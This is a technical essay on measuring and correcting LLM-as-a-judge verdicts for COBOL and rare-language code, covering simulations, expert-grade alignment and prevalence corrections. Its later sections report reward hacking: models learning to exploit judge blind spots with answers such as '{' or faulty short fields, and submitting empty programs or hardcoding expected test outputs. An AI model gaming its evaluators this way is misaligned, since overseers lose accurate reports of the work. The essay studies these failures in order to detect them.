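Even with good test data, a team has to decide how to measure a judge's performance and what result is good enough. Amram and colleagues studied this with a simulation called LaajMeter, which contains no real code or language models.

The researchers started with an imaginary coding model that translates 100 programs. They gave each translation a true quality score from 0 to 30, drawn from the scores one of IBM's real judges had given. They then made 20 better and 20 worse models by moving the scores up or down one point at a time. The resulting 41 models are half a point apart on average, so two models four steps apart differ by about two points.

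The ten imaginary judges add errors to the true scores. All of them are fairly accurate on 20 easy programs, where their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other 80 programs form ten groups of eight, each of which could represent a feature such as an unusual COBOL command. The best judge handles one group badly, the second-best handles two badly, and so on down to the worst, which handles all ten badly. On a group that it handles badly, a judge has a constant bias and random errors with a standard deviation of 5.

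The researchers then tried three measures on pairs of models. The t-test asks whether the judge's average scores for two models differ by more than chance would explain, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a real difference. Kendall's rank correlation asks whether the judge puts the 100 programs in the same order for both models. The ordering test counts how often the judge scores the better model's translation at least as high as the other one. Some of the results were:

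| Measure | Steps between models | Best judge | Fifth judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test (p-value) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| t-test (p-value) | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Rank correlation | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Rank correlation | 10 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Ordering test | 1 | 65% | 62% | 57% |
| Ordering test | 4 | 83% | 76% | 68% |
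| Ordering test | 10 | 94% | 88% | 80% |

The t-test failed because averaging hides a judge's errors. A random error of 5 points on each program shrinks to about 0.5 points when averaged over 100 programs, much less than a true difference of 2 points between the models. Constant biases cancel out because they affect both models equally. Even the worst judge therefore detects that one model is better, so the p-value is almost useless for assessing the judge.

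Rank correlation compares the order of individual programs, which large random errors disrupt. It depended much more on the judge than on how far apart the models were, so a team could use it without knowing that distance exactly. Amram and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.70.

The ordering test, which resembles REFINE's score, also separates good judges from bad ones, but only when the distance between the models is known. The third-best judge scored 80% on models four steps apart, and the worst judge scored the same on models ten steps apart. For the same reason, a REFINE alignment score of 0.9 means little by itself, though REFINE can still compare judges on the same data.

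### What a simulation can establish

The simulation showed that the t-test is a poor way to compare judges. Even though the researchers knew every true score, the test could not separate the best judge from the worst once the models were a few steps apart. A team has little reason to expect it to work better on real COBOL.

The case for rank correlation is weaker because it compares the judge's scores for one model with its scores for another, not with the true scores. A judge that ignored the Java and scored only how difficult the COBOL looked would give both models identical scores and get a correlation of 1. In the simulation, bad judges get low correlations because the researchers gave them large random errors. A real judge that overlooks every rounding error makes the same mistake each time, which may not lower its correlation.

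The threshold of 0.70 also depends on the researchers' choices, such as the size of the errors and the spread of the true scores. Even the best simulated judge falls below it when the models are ten steps apart. A team can adapt the simulation to its own score scale and number of programs, and add a judge that always gives full marks to one kind of faulty translation. If that judge still gets a high rank correlation, the team should not use rank correlation to look for blind spots.

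## Checking a judge against a few expert grades

Deliberately worsened code can show whether a judge distinguishes better work from worse, but not whether its scores match those of people who know the language. IBM had seven COBOL experts to check for that match, and they produced 146 grades. Fandina and colleagues built SparseAlign to choose between judges using so few grades.

### Ranking six models

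Six language models, M1 to M6, explained the same 25 pieces of COBOL from production applications. Each expert received different pieces, between one and ten of them, and graded every model's explanation of them from 1 to 7. Four grades for M3 are missing.

SparseAlign first ranks the six models by the experts' grades and then measures how closely each judge reproduces that ranking. It starts from the averages:

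| Model | Grades | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 5.08 | 1.13 |
| M6 | 25 | 5.08 | 1.32 |
| M3 | 21 | 4.86 | 1.46 |
| M2 | 25 | 4.80 | 1.47 |
| M5 | 25 | 4.52 | 0.90 |
| M4 | 25 | 4.20 | 1.72 |

Two models count as tied if their averages differ by no more than a threshold, which is one sixth of the median standard deviation:

δ = 1.39 / 6 ≈ 0.232

The method goes down the list and adds each model to the current group if it is within δ of every model already there. Otherwise, the model starts a new group.

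The experts then vote on the order within each group. An expert's vote goes to the model with the higher average from that expert, and it counts in proportion to the number of pieces graded. This is the vote between M1 and M6:

| Expert | Pieces graded | Average for M1 | Average for M6 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | M1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 | M6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.00 | 5.50 | M1 |
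| 4 | 3 | 4.00 | 5.33 | M6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.00 | 4.00 | M1 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.20 | 5.70 | M6 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 | M1 |

M6 wins by 14 pieces to 11, or 0.56 to 0.44. The confidence in that order is the difference, 0.12. The order of two models in different groups gets a confidence of 1. The published ranking is M6, M1, M2, M3, M5, M4.

A judge loses points for ranking the models differently and for giving them different scores. For rank disagreement, SparseAlign adds up the confidence of every pair that the judge reverses or ties and divides by the number of pairs, which is 15. The score error is the average gap between the judge's and the experts' average scores for a model, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The published results fit an equal weighting of the two:

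alignment = 1 − (rank disagreement + score error) / 2

Fandina and colleagues tested two real judges and two simulated ones. One of the simulated judges, the near-human judge, copies the experts' grades but changes a tenth of them by one point.

| Judge | Alignment | Score error | Rank disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-human simulation | 0.866 | 0.058 | 0.211 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
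| Llama 3 405B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.475 |

IBM used the judges with the best alignment when deciding which models to release.

### Recomputing the result

The paper prints every grade, so anyone can repeat the calculation. M3's average is 0.223 below the leaders', which is less than the threshold of 0.232. The stated rule therefore puts M3 in the first group, and the votes then place it third, above M2. Fandina and colleagues instead group it with M2 and rank it fourth.

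The published groups return if we use only the 21 pieces for which all six models have grades, because M3 is then 0.29 behind M6. M3's place therefore depends on four missing grades. The vote between M2 and M3 also contains an error. The published result of 0.52 to 0.48 counts the third expert's vote for M3, although that expert graded nothing by M3. Without that vote, M2 wins by 0.57 to 0.43.

A larger problem is that the threshold is too small for 25 grades. With a standard deviation of 1.39, the average of 25 grades has a standard error of 1.39 / √25 ≈ 0.28, which is more than the threshold. The threshold also stays the same however many grades there are, whereas the standard error shrinks as grades are added. M1 leads M2 by 0.28, and SparseAlign assigns that order full confidence. But the standard error of the difference, calculated piece by piece, is 0.29, so a lead this size could easily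 arise by chance.

M4 is very probably worse than the two leaders, M1 and M6, because its grade is 0.88 points below both, a gap of about three standard errors. The order of M1 and M6 is close to chance. M6 got the higher grade on eight pieces and M1 on seven, with ten ties. M6 wins the vote only because the expert who graded ten pieces preferred it. Without that expert, M1 would win by 11 pieces to 4.

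When a ranking is uncertain, so is any score that measures judges against it. Changing a tenth of the grades by one point gave the near-human judge a rank disagreement of 0.211, not far below the better real judge's 0.30. The two real judges are only 0.02 apart in alignment, and Llama 3 405B would score better if rank disagreement counted for less than a third of the total. SparseAlign therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other. It can probably distinguish a good judge from a random one, though the paper reports only one random judge and another draw would score differently.

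Two details make the results hard to reproduce. With confidences of 1, 0.12 and 0.04, the stated formula cannot produce a rank disagreement of 0.30 or 0.38, so the researchers may have counted ties differently. The score errors are also too large to come from simply converting the 1–7 scale to a 0–1 scale. Changing a tenth of the grades by a point moves a model's average by about 0.1 at most, or 0.02 after conversion, yet the near-human judge's error is 0.058. The researchers may have stretched each judge's averages so that its lowest-scoring model gets 0 and its highest gets 1. If so, a judge that gave every explanation two points too many would have a score error of zero, and a team that accepts everything above a fixed score could not detect the problem from that measure.

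### When experts disagree

The seven experts' average grades range from 3.9 to 5.5. Because only one expert graded each piece, nobody can tell whether the fifth expert was strict or received COBOL that is hard to explain. This uncertainty matters a great deal for deciding whether an explanation that a judge scores 5 is good enough, but less for comparing the six models, since each expert graded nearly all of them on the same code.

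Some disagreement between experts and a judge comes from how the question is asked. Suppose an explanation describes every step of a COBOL program correctly but leaves out why the bank runs it. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is adequate. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", an expert who finds both answers defensible has to pick one. People may tend to pick "no" in such cases and a judge "yes", so their grades will differ even when they interpret the code in the same way.

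Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. With one rating per item, the decision differed from that of the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. One rating per item on a form with a "maybe" option, for raters who found both answers reasonable, worked as well as three ratings on a form without it.

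The 30% figure depends on how much disagreement the researchers built into the simulation, and experts probably disagree less about whether a COBOL program works. The simulation is closer to grading explanations and style. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the final version of the study, tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. When raters had to choose a single answer, validation sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

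A COBOL team can likewise add a third option, such as "depends on house rules", and ask the expert to name the rule. Those answers also show which conventions the judge's prompt should include.

Experts make plain mistakes too, as the errors in expert-written Lean statements show, and even a few can distort a judge's measured error rates. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct, and the experts find all 20 faulty ones but also wrongly mark four correct programs as faulty. A perfect judge would accept those four, so measured against the experts' grades, it would appear to pass 4 of 24 faulty programs, or 17%. A second expert should therefore check every case where the judge and the first expert disagree. The second expert should also check some cases where they agree, because otherwise the review would correct only the errors that count against the judge.

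*Thomson* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, recommends a calibration round before the main grading. Experts grade the same items independently, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines. According to the paper, skipping this round is the most common cause of low agreement. It also recommends matching experts to the task by subspecialty. For COBOL, an expert in batch payments may be the wrong person to grade code for the IMS database.

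A team that can collect 150 grades might have three experts grade the same ten items and use the other 120 grades on different items. That would give it a rough idea of how often the experts agree, with only 20 repeated grades.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Teams often want to know what share of a model's programs are correct, and the share that the judge accepts can be far from it. If the judge's two pass rates are known, a short calculation removes the bias. The programs that a judge accepts are a mixture of correct and faulty ones:

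p = θt + (1 − θ)f

Here p is the share that the judge accepts, θ the share that is really correct, t the true pass rate and f the false pass rate. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct COBOL programs and 40% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 62% of a model's programs, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.44, or 44%.

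Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it and applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the separate study.

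If the judge's 40% false pass rate comes from accepting ten of 25 faulty programs, its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%. The table shows how the corrected estimate changes over that interval and how more grades would narrow the interval. It treats the 62% and 90% figures as exact.

| Faulty programs graded | Judge accepted | Interval for false pass rate | Corrected share of correct programs |
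|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 23–59% | 58% down to 9% |
| 50 | 20 | 28–54% | 55% down to 23% |
| 100 | 40 | 31–50% | 53% down to 30% |
| 400 | 160 | 35–45% | 49% down to 38% |

With 25 faulty programs, the model might be right more than half the time or less than a tenth of the time. A team that reported "44%" without the interval would imply far more certainty than it has. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticised COVID-19 surveys for a similar mistake, because they often treated a test's error rates as certain.

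The true pass rate and the share of accepted programs are uncertain as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought the medical formula to language-model judges and give an interval that includes all three sources of error. It is based on this variance:

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/m<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m<sub>0</sub>] / (t − f)²

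Here n is the number of programs graded only by the judge, and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>0</sub> are the numbers that experts graded correct and faulty. Running the judge on more programs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of expert grades, so even a million verdicts cannot make up for having only 25 expert grades. Because the formula divides by (t − f)², uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse at telling correct code from faulty code. When t equals f, the verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

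Lee and colleagues say about 200 expert grades are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points, but their example is unusually favourable. The judge in it accepts 30% of the answers and has a false pass rate of 30%, so the estimated share of correct answers is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50% of the answers, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide from 200 grades split equally between correct and faulty answers. Narrowing it to ten points would take about 900 grades.

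### When the judge adds little

A team that has experts grade 100 programs could ignore the judge and report the share that the experts found correct. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge's corrected verdicts give a more precise estimate than the expert grades alone. A judge that recognises correct and faulty answers equally well has to be right at least 85% of the time, and at 85% it helps only if half of the answers are correct. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, none of the seven judges they tested reached the necessary accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did reach it.

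The correction wastes information when the experts have graded a random sample of the model's own programs, because it uses their grades only to assess the judge and not to measure the model directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the grades for both. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on all programs and subtracts the judge's average error on the graded sample.

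Suppose that experts find 46 of 100 randomly chosen programs correct and that the judge accepts 65 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate is 19 points too high on this sample. It accepts 62% of all the programs, so the estimated share of correct programs is 62 − 19 = 43%.

A refined version, called PPI++, decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all programs − judge's rate on the graded sample)

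Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. For the judge in the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives 46 + 0.5 × (62 − 65) = 44.5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the medical correction when both use the same random sample. Their formulas give the following margins of error for the example, with 100 expert grades and a very large number of verdicts:

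| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction with the two pass rates | ±16.4 points |
| Experts' grades alone | ±9.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±8.4 points |

With PPI++, adding the judge's grades helps about as much as adding 35 expert grades. That is useful where experts are scarce, but it is far from enough to replace them. The medical correction gives worse results than using the expert grades alone.

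The medical correction is still useful because it can use grades from a different set of programs. For example, the judge's pass rates for correct and faulty programs can be measured on a set in which 80% of the programs are correct, then used to correct the score of a model that gets 20% right. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference would be biased in that case. But the medical correction only works if each pass rate is the same in both sets.

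### Error rates from another language

That condition rules out using error rates measured in Python to correct verdicts on COBOL. Suppose a judge has a true pass rate of 90% in both languages but a false pass rate of 20% in Python and 45% in COBOL. If a model gets 40% of its COBOL programs right, the judge will accept 63% of all the model's COBOL programs. With the Python rates, the corrected estimate is (0.63 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 61%. This is still far from the true 40%, but the correction makes the estimate look as if it had been validated.

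Correcting a judge's grades in one language with error rates from another can give an impossible result. With the pass rates that Crupi and colleagues measured, GPT-4-turbo accepts 61% of a set of Java programs when half of them are correct. Correcting this with its Python rates gives an estimate that 236% of the programs are correct. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0% or above 100% can mean the error rates came from an unsuitable population, although a small sample can also produce one. Unsuitable error rates can also give a plausible estimate, and the problem is then easier to miss.

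Rates can also differ within a language. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people who check machines for faulty vibrations, corrects each group of recordings separately because the reviewers' false alarm rate depended on how difficult the recordings were. That rate was 58% in a test of the hardest cases, while the study assumes 5% to 10% for the easy groups. A COBOL team might likewise need separate rates for simple reports and for programs that use IMS.

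### Error rates that differ between models

The correction can also go wrong when a team compares two models in the same language. In a hypothetical case, model A gets 50% of its COBOL programs right and model B gets 45%. The judge accepts 90% of the correct programs from both. It accepts only 20% of A's faulty programs but 50% of B's, because B often makes fields too short and the judge overlooks that fault.

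The judge therefore accepts 55% of A's programs and 68% of B's, so B looks better by 13 points. If the team corrects both figures with an average false pass rate of 35%, they become 36% for A and 60% for B. The gap is still in the wrong direction, and it grows to 24 points because the formula divides it by t − f, which is 0.55 here.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models. Gemma's accuracy was really 4.8 points higher. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

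| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared pass rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate pass rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate grades | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the worse model 33 points ahead, with an interval that made the result seem certain. With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, it again put the worse model ahead, by 21.8 points. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead.

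The pass rates showed the cause. Mistral Large's true pass rate exceeded its false pass rate by 38 points on Qwen's answers but by only 9 points on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with an interval, before comparing corrected scores. This check does not catch every error. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's rates did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points.

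Fiedler could see which estimates were wrong because the questions had known answers. A COBOL team usually has no such answers, so it needs expert grades for each model it compares, which doubles the cost for two models. If it can't afford them, it should report the comparison as undecided when the corrected scores are close.

### Which programs to grade first

Experts should not spend time on programs that fail to compile or fail a reliable test, since those are already known to be faulty. They should first grade two random samples of the remaining programs, one from those the judge accepted and one from those it rejected.

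Suppose the judge has accepted 620 of 1,000 programs and rejected 380. Experts grade 50 from each group and find 32 of the accepted programs and six of the rejected ones correct. Each result has to count in proportion to the size of its group:

0.62 × 32/50 + 0.38 × 6/50 = 0.44

The same weights give the false pass rate, which is the share of faulty programs that the judge accepts. About 223 of the accepted programs and 334 of the rejected ones are faulty, so the rate is 223 / 557, or 40%. Pooling the two groups without weights would give 18 of the 62 faulty programs in the sample, or 29%, and make the judge seem much stricter than it is.

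In this example, about 70 of the 100 grades should go to accepted programs and 30 to rejected ones, rather than 50 to each, because the accepted group is larger and the judge is wrong about more of it. The margin of error is then about 8 points, as good as PPI++ with a simple random sample. The accepted programs are also where the experts will find the kinds of error the judge misses.

If a team already knows which programs are correct, for instance because it introduced the faults itself, it can divide the grades between correct and faulty programs instead. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the example with pass rates of 90% and 40%, about two thirds of the programs should be faulty. The faults need to resemble those the model under test makes, or the rates will not apply to that model.

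One way to choose programs for experts to grade is to pick those the judge is least sure about. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes this strategy and another in which a second model learns to predict where the first will be wrong. Both can find errors quickly, but a judge may well be confident about programs that fall into its blind spots. For example, a COBOL judge that doesn't check field lengths won't be less confident in its grade when a field is too short.

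Programs chosen for their difficulty also make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary programs. The team can leave the grades for these programs out of its estimate, or record each program's chance of being chosen and weight the results accordingly. *Metric Match* (2026) instead tries to select a small set of items on which the judge's agreement with people matches its agreement on the full set.

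A team choosing among several judges can learn little from 25 graded pieces of code when two judges perform similarly, as the IBM data show. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited number of human labels usually helped more when used to correct the scores of a whole panel of judges than when used to drop the less accurate ones. For a rare language, this approach assumes that the judges' errors differ enough for one judge to make up for another, so it is worth having experts also grade some of the programs that every judge accepts, to look for errors they share.

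## Training on a judge's verdicts

Teams also train models on a judge's verdicts, and the judge's errors do more lasting damage there than in evaluation. A few expert grades can correct an inflated score, but a model trained on faulty programs that the judge approved will keep writing faulty programs.

A team can use the judge's verdicts as a filter or as a reward. To filter, the team has a model write a large, fixed set of programs, keeps those the judge accepts, and trains a model to imitate them. To use the verdicts as a reward, the team trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for each task, the judge scores them, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats, often hundreds of times, so unlike in filtering, the judge's scores influence the programs it grades next.

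### Why the same judge does worse with a weak writer

The quality of filtered data depends on the writing model as well as the judge. If a share c of the candidate programs is correct, and the judge has a true pass rate t and a false pass rate f, the share of accepted programs that are correct is:

ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

For a judge that accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones, this gives:

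| Correct candidates | Correct programs among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 1% | 3% |

The judge is equally good in every row. To get data that is 80% correct from a writer that succeeds 10% of the time, the team would need a judge that passes only about 2% of incorrect programs.

Success rates do differ this much between languages. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (Yuki, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on translating programs between 25 languages. About 87% of the translations into Python passed all their tests, compared with 8% into Racket and 3% into Ada. If the judge in the table had filtered these translations, 94% of the accepted Python programs would have been correct, but only 19% of the Racket programs and 9% of the Ada ones.

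Faults that the judge overlooks also become more common in the filtered data. Suppose 1,000 COBOL candidates include 100 correct programs, 200 with a field too short for its amount, and 700 with other faults. The judge accepts 80 of the correct programs, all 200 with short fields, and 70 of the rest. Its false pass rate is still 30%. But the share of programs with a short field rises from 20% of the candidates to 57% of those accepted, and a model trained on the accepted programs will learn short fields as the normal way to write COBOL.

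### Filtered data for COBOL-Coder

Dau and colleagues used language models to filter the training data for COBOL-Coder. Public COBOL was too scarce, so GPT-4o translated Java programs into COBOL and repaired the translations using the compiler's messages, which produced 279,536 pairs that compiled. A language model then scored how well each COBOL program matched the Java, from 0 to 1, and the researchers dropped the 19% of pairs that scored below 0.6. Finally, a model translated the COBOL back into Java, and the researchers used an automatic measure to compare the result with the original. This left 173,042 pairs.

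None of these steps ran the COBOL. GPT-4o was also a weak writer: on a benchmark of 143 small Java programs, its COBOL translations passed the tests only 2% of the time, though without the compiler repairs. Many of the training programs were therefore probably wrong. Training on them still helped a great deal, as these pass@1 scores show:

| Task | Starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder 14B) | COBOL-Coder 14B | GPT-4o |
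|---|---|---|---|
| COBOLEval | 2.7% | 49.3% | 16.4% |
| COBOLCodeBench | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Java to COBOL | 0% | 34.9% | 2.2% |
| COBOL to Java | 3.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |

A likely reason is that the starting model lacked basic COBOL, which it could learn even from faulty programs if they compiled. The share of its COBOLEval programs that compiled rose from 12% to 74%. The training data also included the GitHub programs that compiled and 153,415 questions and answers from textbooks and technical websites. Dau and colleagues don't compare models trained with and without the judge's filter, so the results are stronger evidence for checking training data with a compiler than for filtering it with the judge.

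Three COBOL developers, whose experience ranged from one year to more than ten, also ranked solutions by COBOL-Coder, GPT-4 and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written them. On three Java-to-COBOL translation tasks, they put COBOL-Coder first in eight of nine rankings. On five tasks that required new COBOL, they put it first in eight of 15 rankings and had no preference in three. On two COBOL-to-Java translation tasks, they put it last in five of six. The developers considered the models useful for first drafts, like a junior colleague. For production use, they wanted reliable handling of file status checks and of restarts after a failed job. These are among the things IBM's judges tended to overlook, and a filter that misses such faults will leave them in the training data.

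### When a model learns to please the judge

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the judge never checks field lengths, a COBOL program with a field that is too short earns as much as a correct one. Getting the length right may take extra code, where the model can make mistakes that the judge does detect. Training would then favour the short field.

This effect can be stronger where the model usually fails. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each program with others that the model wrote for the same task:

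advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training reinforces a program more strongly when its advantage is larger. If the judge accepts only one of eight programs, that program has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of 0.54. Training therefore reinforces a wrongly accepted program more than four times as strongly in the first case, which is more typical for a rare language.

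*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The judges sometimes accepted an answer that consisted only of "{" or "Thought process:". A small Qwen model almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers first trained it to produce them occasionally. It then learned to exploit a flaw like this in the judge in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

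They could also predict which flaw the model would exploit first, using a measure they call exposure:

exposure = how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A COBOL team could estimate exposure before training by having an expert read some of the model's programs. In the earlier example, short fields have an exposure of 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.20, and all other faults together have 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Subtle faults in code may behave differently from an answer such as "{", but they are more dangerous in one respect because models already write them without prompting.

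In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics questions, rewarding the answers that the model itself judged correct. Zhou measured accuracy against a separate set of correct answers that neither the model nor the judge saw. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. The judge passed correct answers at nearly the same rate as before, but the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 91%. A judge's pass rates measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end of it.

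The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real accuracy is:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false pass rate − accuracy × (1 − true pass rate)

The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct can never exceed the share that are wrong. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, which left room for a gap of up to 80 points. When the model could reason, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only nine points. A model that is weak in Racket or COBOL therefore has far more room to exploit the judge than one that writes good Python.

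Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem. Averaged over three runs, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that all had to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one under review cut the false pass rate from 72% to 1%, but this method relies on the judge being able to solve the task. For a rare language, it may be better to have the judge work out the expected output for a particular input and then run the program to see whether it matches.

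### Evidence from code

Zhou also measured the gap in code, though without training on the verdicts. A small Qwen model wrote programs for contest problems and judged them itself. About 30% of the programs passed the hidden tests, but the share the judge accepted was 27 points higher. It accepted 45% of the programs that failed the tests.

Experiments that train a coding model against a learned score and also run its programs are less common. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write Python with different rewards and compared its average score on four benchmarks. The model scored 25% before training, 37% after training with rewards from tests, and 29% after training with rewards from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model. On a larger set of problems, training with SkyworkRM collapsed, as the responses grew extremely long and their scores fell. This shows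 that a poor reward can ruin training, but it isn't a clear case of exploitation, because exploitation would have raised the scores.

Another comparison in Python is harder to interpret. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) generated new answers with two published models, one trained on test results and the other on a judge's verdicts. Under 1% of either model's answers had invalid syntax in the original study, but 63% and 67% did in the new run. Because the rate rose for both models, training on the judge's verdicts is unlikely to be the cause, and Fetanat suspects that the models may not have loaded correctly.

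The judge's verdicts barely reflected the damage. The share of problems for which it accepted at least one of 32 answers by the judge-trained model fell only from 97% to 94%. It also accepted 61% of that model's answers that Python could not parse. A parser would have caught all of them with very little compute, so a team should report the share of programs that parse alongside any judge's score.

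No published experiment seems to have tracked both a judge's verdicts and test results while training a model to write code in a rare language. The reasons to expect that the model would exploit the judge come from the mathematics experiments, the way advantages are calculated, and the blind spots that researchers have found in judges of COBOL.

Models can also exploit automatic checks that are too easy to pass. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) gave models partial credit for code that ran without errors, and the models were very likely to learn to submit empty programs. When the reward covered only the tests shown in the task, the models copied the expected answers into the code. Rewarding COBOL code merely for compiling would probably lead to similar behaviour.

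### Rewards from running the code

Agnostics avoids a judge by describing each task in terms of what a program reads and prints, so the same tests work in any language. To add a language, a user writes a few lines of settings that specify how to install it and run a program. A program earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used this to train Qwen3 4B separately in five languages. On contest problems, its pass@1 rose from 11% to 23% in Lua, from 10% to 22% in Julia, from 10% to 15% in R, from 1% to 7% in OCaml, and from 0% to 15% in Fortran, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6%.

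In Fortran, the untrained model almost never succeeded. When the researchers sampled as many programs from it as they used in training, only 158 (0.09%) passed the tests. The judge from the earlier table accepts 30% of faulty programs, so only about one in 400 of the programs it accepted would have been correct. Because the tests let through very few faulty programs, the model could learn even from rare successes, and it wrote 11,400 passing programs over the course of training.

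At the start, OpenAI's o3 read several of the model's faulty Fortran programs and wrote advice on the language, which the researchers included in the training prompt but not in the final test. They also tried fine-tuning the same model on 1,987 Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, but it reached only 3%.

Two smaller models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve with this approach. The tasks all have a single correct output, so the reward does not measure readability or adherence to convention. A mainframe program that updates a database would also need a much more elaborate test environment.

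Yuki and colleagues started with Python programs and used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to convert their tests into 24 other languages. They then ran millions of translated programs against these tests and used the results to train a reward model that predicts whether a translation will pass. During reinforcement learning, only this model scored new translations, so the researchers did not have to run code in 25 languages at every step.

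They grouped the languages by how many people use them on GitHub. These are the pass@1 scores before and after training, when the models answered without extended reasoning:

| Target languages | 4B model before | 4B model after | 9B model before | 9B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 68.1% | 81.9% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| Mid-tier | 44.5% | 66.1% | 51.7% | 72.2% |
| Long-tail | 24.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% | 43.3% |
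| All 25 | 45.1% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 66.0% |

The mid-tier languages gained most, largely because of Perl, where the 9B model's score rose from 9% to 68%, and Lua, where it rose from 27% to 76%. Its score also rose from 30% to 87% in Ruby, a popular language that Qwen surely knew already. Jumps of this size suggest that the model was learning to write code in the form the tests required. Fewer compilation errors account for more than half of the additional successes.

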